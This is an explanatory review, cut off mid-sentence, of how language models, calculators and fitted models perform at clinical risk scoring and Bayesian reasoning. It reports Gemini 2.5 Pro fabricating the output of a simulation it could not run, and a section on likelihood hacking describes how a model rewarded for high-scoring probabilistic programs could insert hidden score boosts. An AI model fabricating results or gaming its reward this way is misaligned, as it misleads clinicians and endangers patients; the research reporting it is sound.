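A different but sensible rule can't explain all these errors. In 2% to 3% of comparisons, Claude gave a lower risk category to a patient who had all of another patient's risk factors and at least one more. This can't happen under any rule that adds points for risk factors. A long list of absent findings also seems to have lowered the ratings, although absent findings add no points to the score.

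The test measures agreement with the score, not accuracy on real patients, and it gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. More than half of the 384 combinations are high-risk. Heston and Hwang never told Claude to use the score, and they asked for a one-word answer, which discouraged it from working through the sum. Still, a few lines of code would classify all 384 patients correctly every time, so a hospital that wants the Geneva score has no reason to let a language model do the addition.

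### Extracting the facts for a calculator

In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) separated reading errors from calculation errors. They gave eleven language models 30 invented case notes and asked for a risk category based on SCORE2, a European formula for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. They measured agreement with a panel of cardiologists on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.69, while eight practising doctors together scored 0.52.

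The language models extracted facts from the notes almost perfectly. When the researchers used a spreadsheet to calculate SCORE2 from those facts, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for all eleven models on the 20 cases where the score applied. The prompt had not included the formula, so the original errors came partly from misremembering it as well as from bad arithmetic. The other ten patients had conditions such as diabetes or existing artery disease, for which the guidelines assign a risk category without SCORE2. A calculator would still produce a number for these patients, so any system that uses one has to check for such conditions first.

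Real hospital letters are longer and messier. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on records from a German heart centre. The records covered 179 patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and 76 with a severely narrowed heart valve. The test used three scores: CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which estimates the risk of stroke; HAS-BLED, the risk of serious bleeding; and EuroSCORE II, the risk of dying from heart surgery. Two cardiologists worked out the correct scores from the same records, and a third settled their disagreements.

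The researchers compared the scores recorded by the treating doctors with scores produced in three ways using a language model. In the first, the model read the records and gave the score itself. In the second, it looked up published papers about the score, extracted each item and passed it to a calculator. The third, which the researchers call the pipeline, also used a calculator, but the model followed experts' written instructions for each item. As before, an agreement of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

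| Method | Agreement on risk category | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctors | 0.31 | 1.34 |
| Language model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Published papers and calculator | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Expert instructions and calculator | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The calculator removed most of the large numerical errors, but agreement on the category hardly improved until the experts' instructions were added. The exact size of the typical error means little because it is an average that mixes points on two of the scores with percentage points on EuroSCORE II. This pattern resembles the results from Leeds, where the form and its definitions mattered as well as the calculation.

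HAS-BLED shows why the instructions were necessary. It gives a point for hypertension only if the systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) is above 160. The language models working alone often applied the usual meaning of hypertension and gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was under control. The instructions also included a rule for inferring diabetes from a blood sugar test when no letter mentioned the diagnosis.

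On average, the pipeline got 99.3% of the items right for HAS-BLED, 97.4% for CHA₂DS₂-VASc and 95.0% for EuroSCORE II. The language models alone got 92% to 93% right. The gap is wider for a complete score. CHA₂DS₂-VASc has seven items, so if errors are independent, the pipeline gets all seven right for about 83% of patients, and a language model alone does so for about 55%. The least reliable items needed interpretation, such as how far heart failure limits a patient's daily activity. The cardiologists also disagreed most about those items, so some of the remaining errors may reflect unclear definitions.

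The arithmetic mattered most for EuroSCORE II. It multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results to get a number y, and converts y into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

If y is −3, the risk is 4.7%, and if y is −2, it is 11.9%. Roeschl and colleagues recalculated the score from the items that each language model had listed in its answer. For five of the six models, the result matched the stated score at most 15.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more consistent, but a good share of its scores still didn't follow from the items it listed. On CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which only requires adding simple points, all six models' scores matched more than 97% of the time.

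The pipeline outperformed the doctors, but its advantage is easy to overstate. The doctors' scores came from routine letters, and some may have been copied from earlier visits. Doctors had recorded HAS-BLED for only 20% of the patients with atrial fibrillation. The doctors would surely have done better with a calculator and enough time. Staff had also corrected scanning errors that affected important facts. All the records came from one hospital, and the pipeline's instructions may suit that hospital's style.

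The errors affected treatment. Among 142 patients with a doctor's CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, the pipeline using DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified 11 who should have been offered blood thinners and two who may not have needed them. The doctors and the pipeline both missed another two who should have had them.

### QRISK2: a sound formula with the wrong history

Filling in a calculator automatically can also introduce errors that go unnoticed for years. Family doctors in England used the QRISK2 formula to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. SystmOne, a widely used records system made by TPP, included QRISK2 and could take the patient's history directly from the record.

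The software did not pass on the history correctly. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that some diagnosis codes had been left out of the tool. There were also mistakes in translating QRISK2's codes into the set SystmOne used. A letter to doctors in *In full*, signed by Geddes for NHS England, says that scores since 2009 may have been wrong. Scores were unaffected if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the details, or used the online version.

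TPP estimated that the fault had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. According to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracies for some months before TPP disabled the tool in May 2016. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, had ordered it to do so. By 9 June, the MHRA (2016) had confirmed that TPP had fixed the problem, and it judged the overall risk to patients to be low.

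Most of the errors were small, so they mattered mainly near a treatment threshold. Doctors were supposed to offer statins, which lower cholesterol, when the risk was above 10%. Suppose a patient's true risk is 12%, including a 1.4-fold increase from one diagnosis. If the code for that diagnosis never reaches the formula, the score is 8.6% and the doctor doesn't offer the drug.

Correcting the scores did not fully solve the problem. Some patients were already taking statins because their original scores were above 10%, but their corrected scores were below 10%. The drug had lowered the cholesterol reading used in the formula, so nobody could tell what their risk would have been without treatment. Geddes enclosed advice that doctors explain this uncertainty and let patients choose whether to continue.

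A practice could have found the fault by typing a few patients' details into the online version and comparing the results. The same check would work for a language model that fills in a calculator. The model could also compare the coded history with the written notes and flag any diagnosis that appears in only one of them.

### The Epic sepsis model: a formula that did not travel

The QRISK2 errors came from wrong inputs to a sound formula. With the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of hospital records software, the model itself performed worse than reported. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63.

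In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports the researchers' explanation that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan team removed scores from after the doctors had acted, when a warning comes too late to help.

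At the alert threshold the team studied, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Later studies confirmed the gap. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across sites, which is more evidence that a model's accuracy can vary between hospitals.

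Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method, a large set of decision trees, and a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had tuned it locally, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The table compares the systems at the score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

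| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every hospital. On the same visits, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But even at MetroHealth, where the new version ranked patients best, four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis. Sepsis is rare there, so false alarms outnumber true ones even though only 4% of patients without sepsis are flagged. A language model that treated an alert as a diagnosis would usually be wrong. The same score also means different things at different hospitals, since Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught with 37.

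These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model is unreliable then if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were also still using the first version of the model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### Language models against fitted models

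When language models and fitted models work from the same tables of patient data, the fitted models usually perform better. *REACT-LLM* (2025) compared 15 language models with conventional methods on seven clinical prediction tasks. The language models typically trailed by 10% to 20%, and only Gemini 2 Flash came first on any task, on one of the three measures. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) reports a similar gap on hospital records, and found that asking the language models to reason step by step made their rankings worse. It tested only a very small model and Llama 3.3 70B, so it is weak evidence about the best current models. The more recent GPT-5.1 also trailed a fitted network in the *TRIAGE* comparison.

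Some of the reported gaps are less reliable. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reports that logistic regression diagnosed coronary disease with 84% accuracy, against 67% for a GPT model and 60% for Gemini. The language models' percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 patients, 15 of them ill. If so, each model identified 14 of the 15 ill patients but also diagnosed the disease in 9 or 11 of the healthy ones. That sample would be far too small to measure the gap well, though both models showed the same caution as GPT-5.5 in the brain haemorrhage study, to a greater degree.

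Language models do better on cancer survival. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* found that their estimates of individual survival times were surprisingly competitive, and that the language models prioritised much the same facts as specialised models. However, their accuracy varied across cancers and institutions.

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) trained language models on clinical notes and on what later happened to the patients, and their predictions improved substantially. This supports the explanation *TRIAGE* suggested, that fitted models do better because they have learned from outcomes. The choice between a language model and a formula may therefore matter less than whether either one has been fitted to relevant outcomes.

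Many hospitals have no such fitted model for the question at hand. *MedJev* (2026) points out that a language model can still make useful predictions without local training data, but its probabilities may be inaccurate for local patients. A hospital can test for this with a few hundred past cases and correct a consistent overestimate without retraining the language model.

### Facts that the score leaves out

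In most of these comparisons, the language model received the same table of measurements as the fitted model, turned into sentences. Without written notes, it couldn't use its most obvious advantage, which is finding information that the table leaves out. A fairer test would give the language model the full notes and the fitted model its usual inputs, then check both against what happened to the patients.

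The language model would have to find the extra facts reliably. In the SCORE2 study, 16 of the 30 case notes contained relevant information that the formula omits, such as calcium in the heart's arteries or sleep apnoea. Ferreira Santos and colleagues measured how well the models extracted these facts on a scale where 1 means no omissions and no false findings. GPT-4o scored 0.99 on the formula's own inputs but only 0.74 on the additional facts. A newer model may do better, but developers should measure this before letting a language model override a score because of such facts.

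A language model can also help extend a risk score instead of overriding it. Roeschl and colleagues note that doctors have preferred short scores partly because they had to calculate them by hand. If a language model can extract dozens of facts from the notes, statisticians can fit larger models that include them. Coronary calcium would then get a weight based on past patients, and the language model would have less to judge alone.

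### Trials of advice in real clinics

The best evidence on whether a language model's advice helps patients comes from a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without a language model that checked their notes and gave advice. The officers treated 9,691 patients and could ignore the advice.

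Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the language model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and the uneven spread of the two groups across clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the language model. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish that the language model reduced treatment failure. The officers' notes improved with the language model, and experts were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

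The main problem was probably that the officers followed too little of the language model's advice, most of which was sound. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and rated 92% of its responses definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' choice was justified in only 28% of cases.

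Clinicians also let some bad advice through. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier period, when 16 Kenyan clinics were already using such a tool. The language model gave harmful advice in 115 cases, and that advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of them. In 118 cases, its advice led the clinician to remove a risk that had been in the original notes.

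No group in the Kenyan trial used an explicit model. Nobody had to accept the language model's answer, so the trial shows only the effect of offering advice, as does the 1992 trial of a program for abdominal pain. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

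## Can language models do the Bayesian calculation themselves?

Designers of hybrids usually assume that language models can't update probabilities properly. BIRD and MoBayes, for example, ask a language model for small pieces of information and do the Bayesian arithmetic outside it. There was good evidence for this assumption. The order of the evidence shouldn't affect a Bayesian update, since multiplying the odds by 6 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 3 and then by 6. But *Everything Is Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that language models' predictions change with the order of the examples in the prompt.

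Newer models can reason step by step before answering, and many can run code. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), a University of Oxford study, tested whether the assumption still holds for them.

### Betting against a language model

Someone whose probabilities contradict one another can lose money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two events will occur, and a gambler gives the first a probability of 60% and the second 50%. The gambler should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the first event occurs, and 50p for a similar ticket on the second. Together the tickets cost £1.10 and pay back £1, so the gambler loses 10p whichever event occurs. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and it is possible only if the gambler's probabilities break a basic rule of probability.

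Filbry and colleagues tested three rules on questions about future events, using ten scenarios for each rule. The table gives an example of each failure from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered every question in a separate conversation.

| Rule | First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win? | 55% |
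| A narrower event is no more probable than a broader one | When October 2026 ends, will Russia hold at least 70% of Donbass? | 60% | Will it hold at least 75%? | 80% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | Will a conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

Across separate conversations, the three models tested broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios, with few exceptions. Within a single conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of all the scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B in only one of the 30.

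The first result probably makes the models look worse than they are. A scenario counted as a failure if it contained any contradiction, however small, and the test of narrower events required the answers for six closely spaced thresholds to all be in order. A model whose answers varied randomly by two or three points would often fail. The second test is easy, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 50% only has to subtract it from 100%. Passing also doesn't make the probabilities accurate, since giving heads 99% and tails 1% is coherent but wrong for a fair coin.

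The failures across conversations matter more for a hospital, where each patient would normally get a new conversation. Two patients with identical findings could get different probabilities, whereas an explicit model would give both the same one. Filbry and colleagues are optimistic about language models but still recommend an explicit record of the probabilities to keep them consistent between conversations.

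### Animals and invented proteins

The next test was a game of twenty questions about 40 animals. Nobody has a table of the probability that the answer to a question like "Does it swim?" is yes for each animal, so the researchers asked the language model for these probabilities one at a time and combined them with Bayes' rule. They then compared the result with the probabilities the model gave after seeing all the answers together. A model that is wrong about animals could still do well, because the test measures only whether its probabilities are consistent with each other.

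The researchers generated worlds containing eight fictional proteins to create a test with known right answers that the language model could not have learned from its training data. The model received the prior probability of each protein, a full description of how its attributes varied, and the results of up to six experiments. It then had to give the probability of each protein.

In the simple worlds, each experiment revealed one attribute exactly, and the attributes followed bell curves. If an attribute has mean μ and variance σ² in a given protein, the likelihood of measuring y is

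e^(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

In a smaller example with four equally likely proteins, the measurement was −1.47. The formula gives a likelihood of 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two. The likelihood ratio of Xylocorein to Nebulase is therefore about 29, and Xylocorein has a probability of 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B gave exactly 96.7% when it reasoned step by step. Without reasoning it gave 64.3%, as if the ratio were 1.8.

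Without reasoning, all five models tested strayed far from Bayes' rule after a few experiments or questions. In both games, they ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian calculation did. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact probabilities in the simple protein worlds, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian reference at every stage. It also stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. The remaining errors in the protein worlds came from arithmetic slips or from running out of room to finish the calculation. The models also spent thousands of words rechecking answers that were already right, which would be expensive to do for every patient.

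In the hard worlds, the attributes depended on one another in complicated ways and no exact formula existed. The usual solution is to simulate by drawing many random values for each protein and averaging how well they fit the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose this method, but it had no way to run code, so it described a simulation and made up the output. The table shows one case.

| Protein | Reference | Made-up simulation | Told not to simulate | With Python |
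|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

When told not to simulate, Gemini stopped fabricating, but it then reasoned from average values and ruled out two proteins with a combined probability of 42%, and no later experiment could have returned them to consideration. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein, and the results matched the reference.

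Language models may make up simulation results less often now, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model and Gemma 4 31B didn't make any up in the same situation. A language model still needs a working code tool for this kind of problem, and developers should check that the code really ran.

### Choosing what to ask

In the main Oxford tests, an outside program used the language model's probabilities to select each experiment or question. The tests therefore measured how well the models interpret evidence, but not how well they decide which evidence to gather.

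Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the two abilities separately. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times, then guesses which one is the 90% button. If the first press shows red, the probability that the pressed button is the 90% button rises from 25% to 37.5%. The best possible strategy wins 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, roughly the same as the best language model.

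Extended reasoning reduced the losses from misinterpreting evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced the losses from poorly chosen button presses by only 3.0. Several models interpreted the evidence at least as well as people did, but all of them were worse than people at choosing which button to press.

*BED-LLM* (2025) describes a system that leaves this choice to an outside program. In its version of twenty questions, the language model lists animals that fit the answers so far and suggests questions. For each animal and question, it also gives the probability of a "yes". The program treats the listed animals as equally likely and, like MoBayes, asks the question with the highest expected information gain. It calculates the gain in a different but equivalent way:

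entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer once the animal is known

Subtracting the second term gives vague questions a low gain. Suppose eight animals remain, of which four certainly swim and four certainly don't. "Does it swim?" has a gain of 1 − 0 = 1 bit. "Is it interesting?" might get a "yes" half the time for every animal. Its answer is just as hard to predict, but the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 because the answer wouldn't help tell the animals apart.

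BED-LLM clearly outperformed earlier methods with the models of its time. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt it and compared it with three newer reasoning models playing by themselves. The models did as well or better without the outside program, so the researchers concluded that such programs may no longer be necessary.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because the prompt for the models playing alone included most of BED-LLM's method: list up to ten possible animals, propose up to ten questions, calculate the expected information gain of each and ask the best one. The comparison shows that a reasoning model can carry out the method without an outside program, but not that it would have come up with the method unprompted. Language models also contain a lot of information about animals, so the result may not carry over to subjects they cover less well.

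### Wrong beliefs and wrong actions

A bad decision can come from a wrong probability or from a failure to act on the right one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a study from Northwestern University, measured the two separately. Let L(a) be the average cost of action a, calculated with the correct probability. Then

belief loss = L(best action for the stated probability) − L(best action for the correct probability)

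action loss = L(action taken) − L(best action for the stated probability)

The two add up to the total cost of the mistake. The paper's name for action loss is "optimization residual".

The ovarian patient's scan puts her probability of cancer at 40%. If missing a cancer counts as a harm of 9 and a needless extensive operation as a harm of 1, the extensive operation has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the conservative one 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. With these values, the extensive operation has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of cancer is above 10%.

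| Stated probability | Operation chosen | Belief loss | Action loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Extensive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Extensive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Conservative | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 40% | Conservative | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5% | Extensive | 3 | −3 | 0 |

An error that doesn't move the probability across the threshold doesn't make the decision worse, as in the second row. In the last row, the language model makes the right choice despite stating an inaccurate probability, which suggests that the stated probability didn't determine the choice.

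Sun and colleagues gave language models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome. The models estimated the probability of the outcome for a new case and, in separate conversations, made decisions under nine different sets of costs. With reasoning, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no loss when there was one feature or none. GPT-5.5 lost 0.5% of the maximum possible cost with three features and 2.1% with five, mostly because of its beliefs. Without reasoning, it lost 2.9% with three features and 3.4% with five, and more than half of that was action loss.

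The researchers also gave GPT-5.5 a probability and the costs, and asked only for the decision. With reasoning, it always chose the action they implied. Without reasoning, it did so 88% of the time. So a language model can accept an explicit model's probability and still make the wrong decision. It is safer to let a line of code compare the probability with the threshold.

Most of the belief loss in the best models came from missing information, not calculation errors. The researchers had generated the data so that the outcome depended only on how many features a case had, but they didn't tell the models this. Suppose a new case has two of the five features. If 20 of the 50 past cases with two features in the table had the outcome, the correct probability is 40%. But only about five of those 50 cases have the same two features as the new one. If three of those five had the outcome, a model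 that counts only exact matches will answer 60%.

GPT-5.5 seems to have answered with roughly the frequency among exact matches. When Sun and colleagues rescored its answers using that frequency as the correct probability, nearly all its loss disappeared. It had calculated accurately from a different assumption that the prompt didn't rule out. Across all the models, the same rescoring reduced the average loss by 18% with three features and 25% with five.

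### Training on probabilities or on decisions

Sun and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, in several ways. One task was to decide whether to issue a hail warning. The correct probabilities came from a Bayesian network designed by experts. The table shows how much the losses changed, in percentage points of the maximum possible cost, when the model gave its probabilities and decisions in separate conversations.

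| Rewarded for | Belief loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −12.5 | −2.4 |
| Good decisions | −2.0 | −18.4 |
| Each, on separate examples | −13.6 | −15.9 |

Training on probabilities greatly improved the probabilities but barely helped the decisions, unless the model stated its probability before deciding in the same conversation. In that case, the total loss fell by 11.1 points. Training on decisions improved the decisions much more than the probabilities, which suggests that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. The pattern was similar on simulated clinical notes. With another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, training on probabilities made the hail decisions worse.

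A developer who wants a model to decide well and report its probabilities honestly therefore has to train and test it for both. A model that has learned only to decide well may give a doctor a probability that has little to do with its recommendation.

### Imitating a Bayesian program

An explicit model can also be used to train a language model. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend one of three flights to a simulated user, see which flight the user preferred, and repeat this for five rounds. A Bayesian program did the same task by keeping a probability for each of 624 possible sets of preferences. They then trained copies of Gemma 2 9B either on the user's actual choices or on the Bayesian program's guesses, many of which were wrong. The table shows how often each one recommended the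 right flight. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma, trained on real choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma, trained on the program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

A model learns better from the program's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from the right answers. After one round nobody can know what the user wants, so the right answer partly reflects information that isn't in the conversation. The program's guess is the best one available from the evidence so far, and a model can learn to reproduce it.

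The skill carried over to new tasks. After training on the program's guesses about flights, the model chose the right hotel 66% of the time, up from 37%, and the right product in an online shop 73% of the time, up from 54%. Nobody had a Bayesian program for the shop, because the possible preferences were too varied to list. This transfer is an advantage over deferring to an explicit model, which works only where someone has been able to write one.

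The trained models even outperformed the Bayesian program they had learned from when real people chose the flights. The program's arithmetic was exact, but it assumed, wrongly for these users, that all preferences were equally common and that people always follow them. Most people like cheap flights and sometimes choose inconsistently.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined how the trained copies of Gemma reach their recommendations. The copy trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the copy trained on real choices 69%. The researchers then estimated the user's preferences from each copy's internal activity. When they put those estimates into the program's formula for choosing a flight, agreement rose to 86% for the first copy and 78% for the second. The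 first copy was therefore already using nearly all the information the researchers could find in it, while the second was leaving some unused.

They also altered the preferences represented inside the first copy. Its recommendations often, but not always, changed as Bayes' rule requires, and the paper concludes that it is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker". All these models are small and date from 2024. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training would help larger models or models that reason step by step.

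### Calculating is not knowing

These tests give the language model the evidence it needs, and the protein worlds also give it every probability, so the tests measure calculation rather than knowledge of the world. A patient's notes don't include how often benign tumours look suspicious on a scan, so someone has to provide that number.

Suppose the ovarian patient has both findings, and a language model with Python misremembers the scan's likelihood ratio as 2 instead of 6. It will calculate a 40% probability of cancer instead of 67%, even though its arithmetic is correct. Better reasoning does not fix this kind of error, and the probabilities that language models supply from memory are often poor.

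The Oxford results therefore weaken the case for having a separate program do the calculation, but not the case for using numbers counted from patients. The MoBayes control experiment fits this view, since the Bayesian module had no advantage over a large language model when that model had supplied the module's table.

### When the language model writes the program

The program that Gemini wrote for the hard protein world was itself an explicit model. Gemini didn't have to make any important assumptions, because the researchers had described the whole world in the prompt. With a real patient, a language model would have to decide which diseases to consider, which prior to use and which findings to treat as independent.

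The language model could easily make different choices in different conversations. For the ovarian patient, it might write one program that uses the prior from regional hospitals and another that uses the prior from specialist centres, and both would run without an error message.

*BayesAgent* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) leaves even more to the language model. Without help from an expert, the model chooses a few hidden variables, such as whether a search result is relevant to the question, and decides how they depend on one another. The method improved calibration on science questions. But it describes the links between variables in words instead of tables of numbers, and the model estimates the probabilities instead of calculating them. A reader can therefore see which variables the model chose but can't recalculate the probabilities.

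Code is easier to check, though a reviewer has to know what to look for. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) explains that programs in probabilistic programming languages keep a running logarithmic score of how well each possibility fits the evidence. Most of these languages also let a program add any number to that score. If a program for the ovarian patient added 2 whenever the tumour was malignant, it would multiply the odds of cancer by e², or about 7.4, and raise her probability from 40% to 83% with no new evidence. A reviewer who checked only the prior and the likelihood ratios would miss the added line. If developers reward a language model for writing programs that score well, it could learn to add such lines instead of improving the program.

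Nobody has time to review a new program for every patient. A hospital could instead have the language model write one program for everyone with the same complaint, ask doctors and statisticians to correct its assumptions, and test it on past patients. It could then use the corrected program for every new patient with that complaint until someone approves a change.

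## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

A risk model can have correct inputs, exact arithmetic and well-calibrated probabilities, and still give dangerous advice about treatment. The best-known example is from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, which is cheaper than a hospital stay and usually more comfortable.

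*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models, including logistic regression, naive Bayes, a set of if-then rules and a neural network. The data covered 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each patient's record contained 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

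Rich Caruana, one of the project's members, later reported with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule-learning program had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Logistic regression learned the same pattern, and the researchers assumed that the neural network had too.

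Caruana and colleagues give no figures on who went to intensive care, and the 1997 paper doesn't mention the asthma rule. The pattern also appears in Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*, which reports that among Americans hospitalized with pneumonia, urinary or skin infections in 2012, those with asthma had 59% lower adjusted odds of dying in hospital. Intensive care may be only part of the reason. Doctors may also admit people with asthma when their pneumonia is still mild, which would lower the death rate among those admitted. Under either explanation, the low death rate isn't evidence that asthma is protective.

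### Why the researchers rejected the neural network

The project also had a second set of 2,287 patients, some of whom had recovered at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used this set to predict death, severe complications and emergency admissions to intensive care. A neural network had the highest AUROC, 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

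The researchers still judged the network too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the network, such as retraining it without the asthma variable, but they worried about the patterns they hadn't found. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody could have spotted that among its thousands of weights.

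Choosing a readable model probably reduced accuracy by less than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 when it was trained on 1,200 patients instead of 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that its method of selecting variables had hurt its performance. The if-then rules, which were also readable, scored 0.85.

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had built a readable model without losing accuracy. It has a separate graph for each variable, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and it adds up these effects along with ten terms for pairs of variables. On the original 14,199 patients it had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.84 for logistic regression and 0.85 for a random forest, which is much harder to read. Anyone looking at the asthma graph could see that the model wrongly treated asthma as lowering the risk. The graphs also showed lower risk for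 chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had missed. An expert can delete a suspect graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the others.

### Two questions with different answers

Suppose 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without it come to a hospital. The numbers below are invented. Assume for now that, within each group, the doctors' decision to admit a patient or send them home does not depend on how ill the patient is.

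| | Stayed in hospital | Deaths among them | Went home | Deaths among them | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 900 | 63 (7%) | 100 | 25 (25%) | 88 (8.8%) |
| No asthma | 500 | 25 (5%) | 500 | 80 (16%) | 105 (10.5%) |

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous in both places. Fewer patients with asthma die overall only because nine in ten of them stay in hospital.

A model that uses only asthma status to predict death will assign a risk of 8.8% to patients with asthma and 10.5% to the rest. Both figures are perfectly calibrated and will stay so as long as doctors don't change how they treat patients. But if the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, all the patients with asthma go home, and 250 of them die instead of 88.

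van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the model's figure the risk "under current care". For patients with asthma, it is

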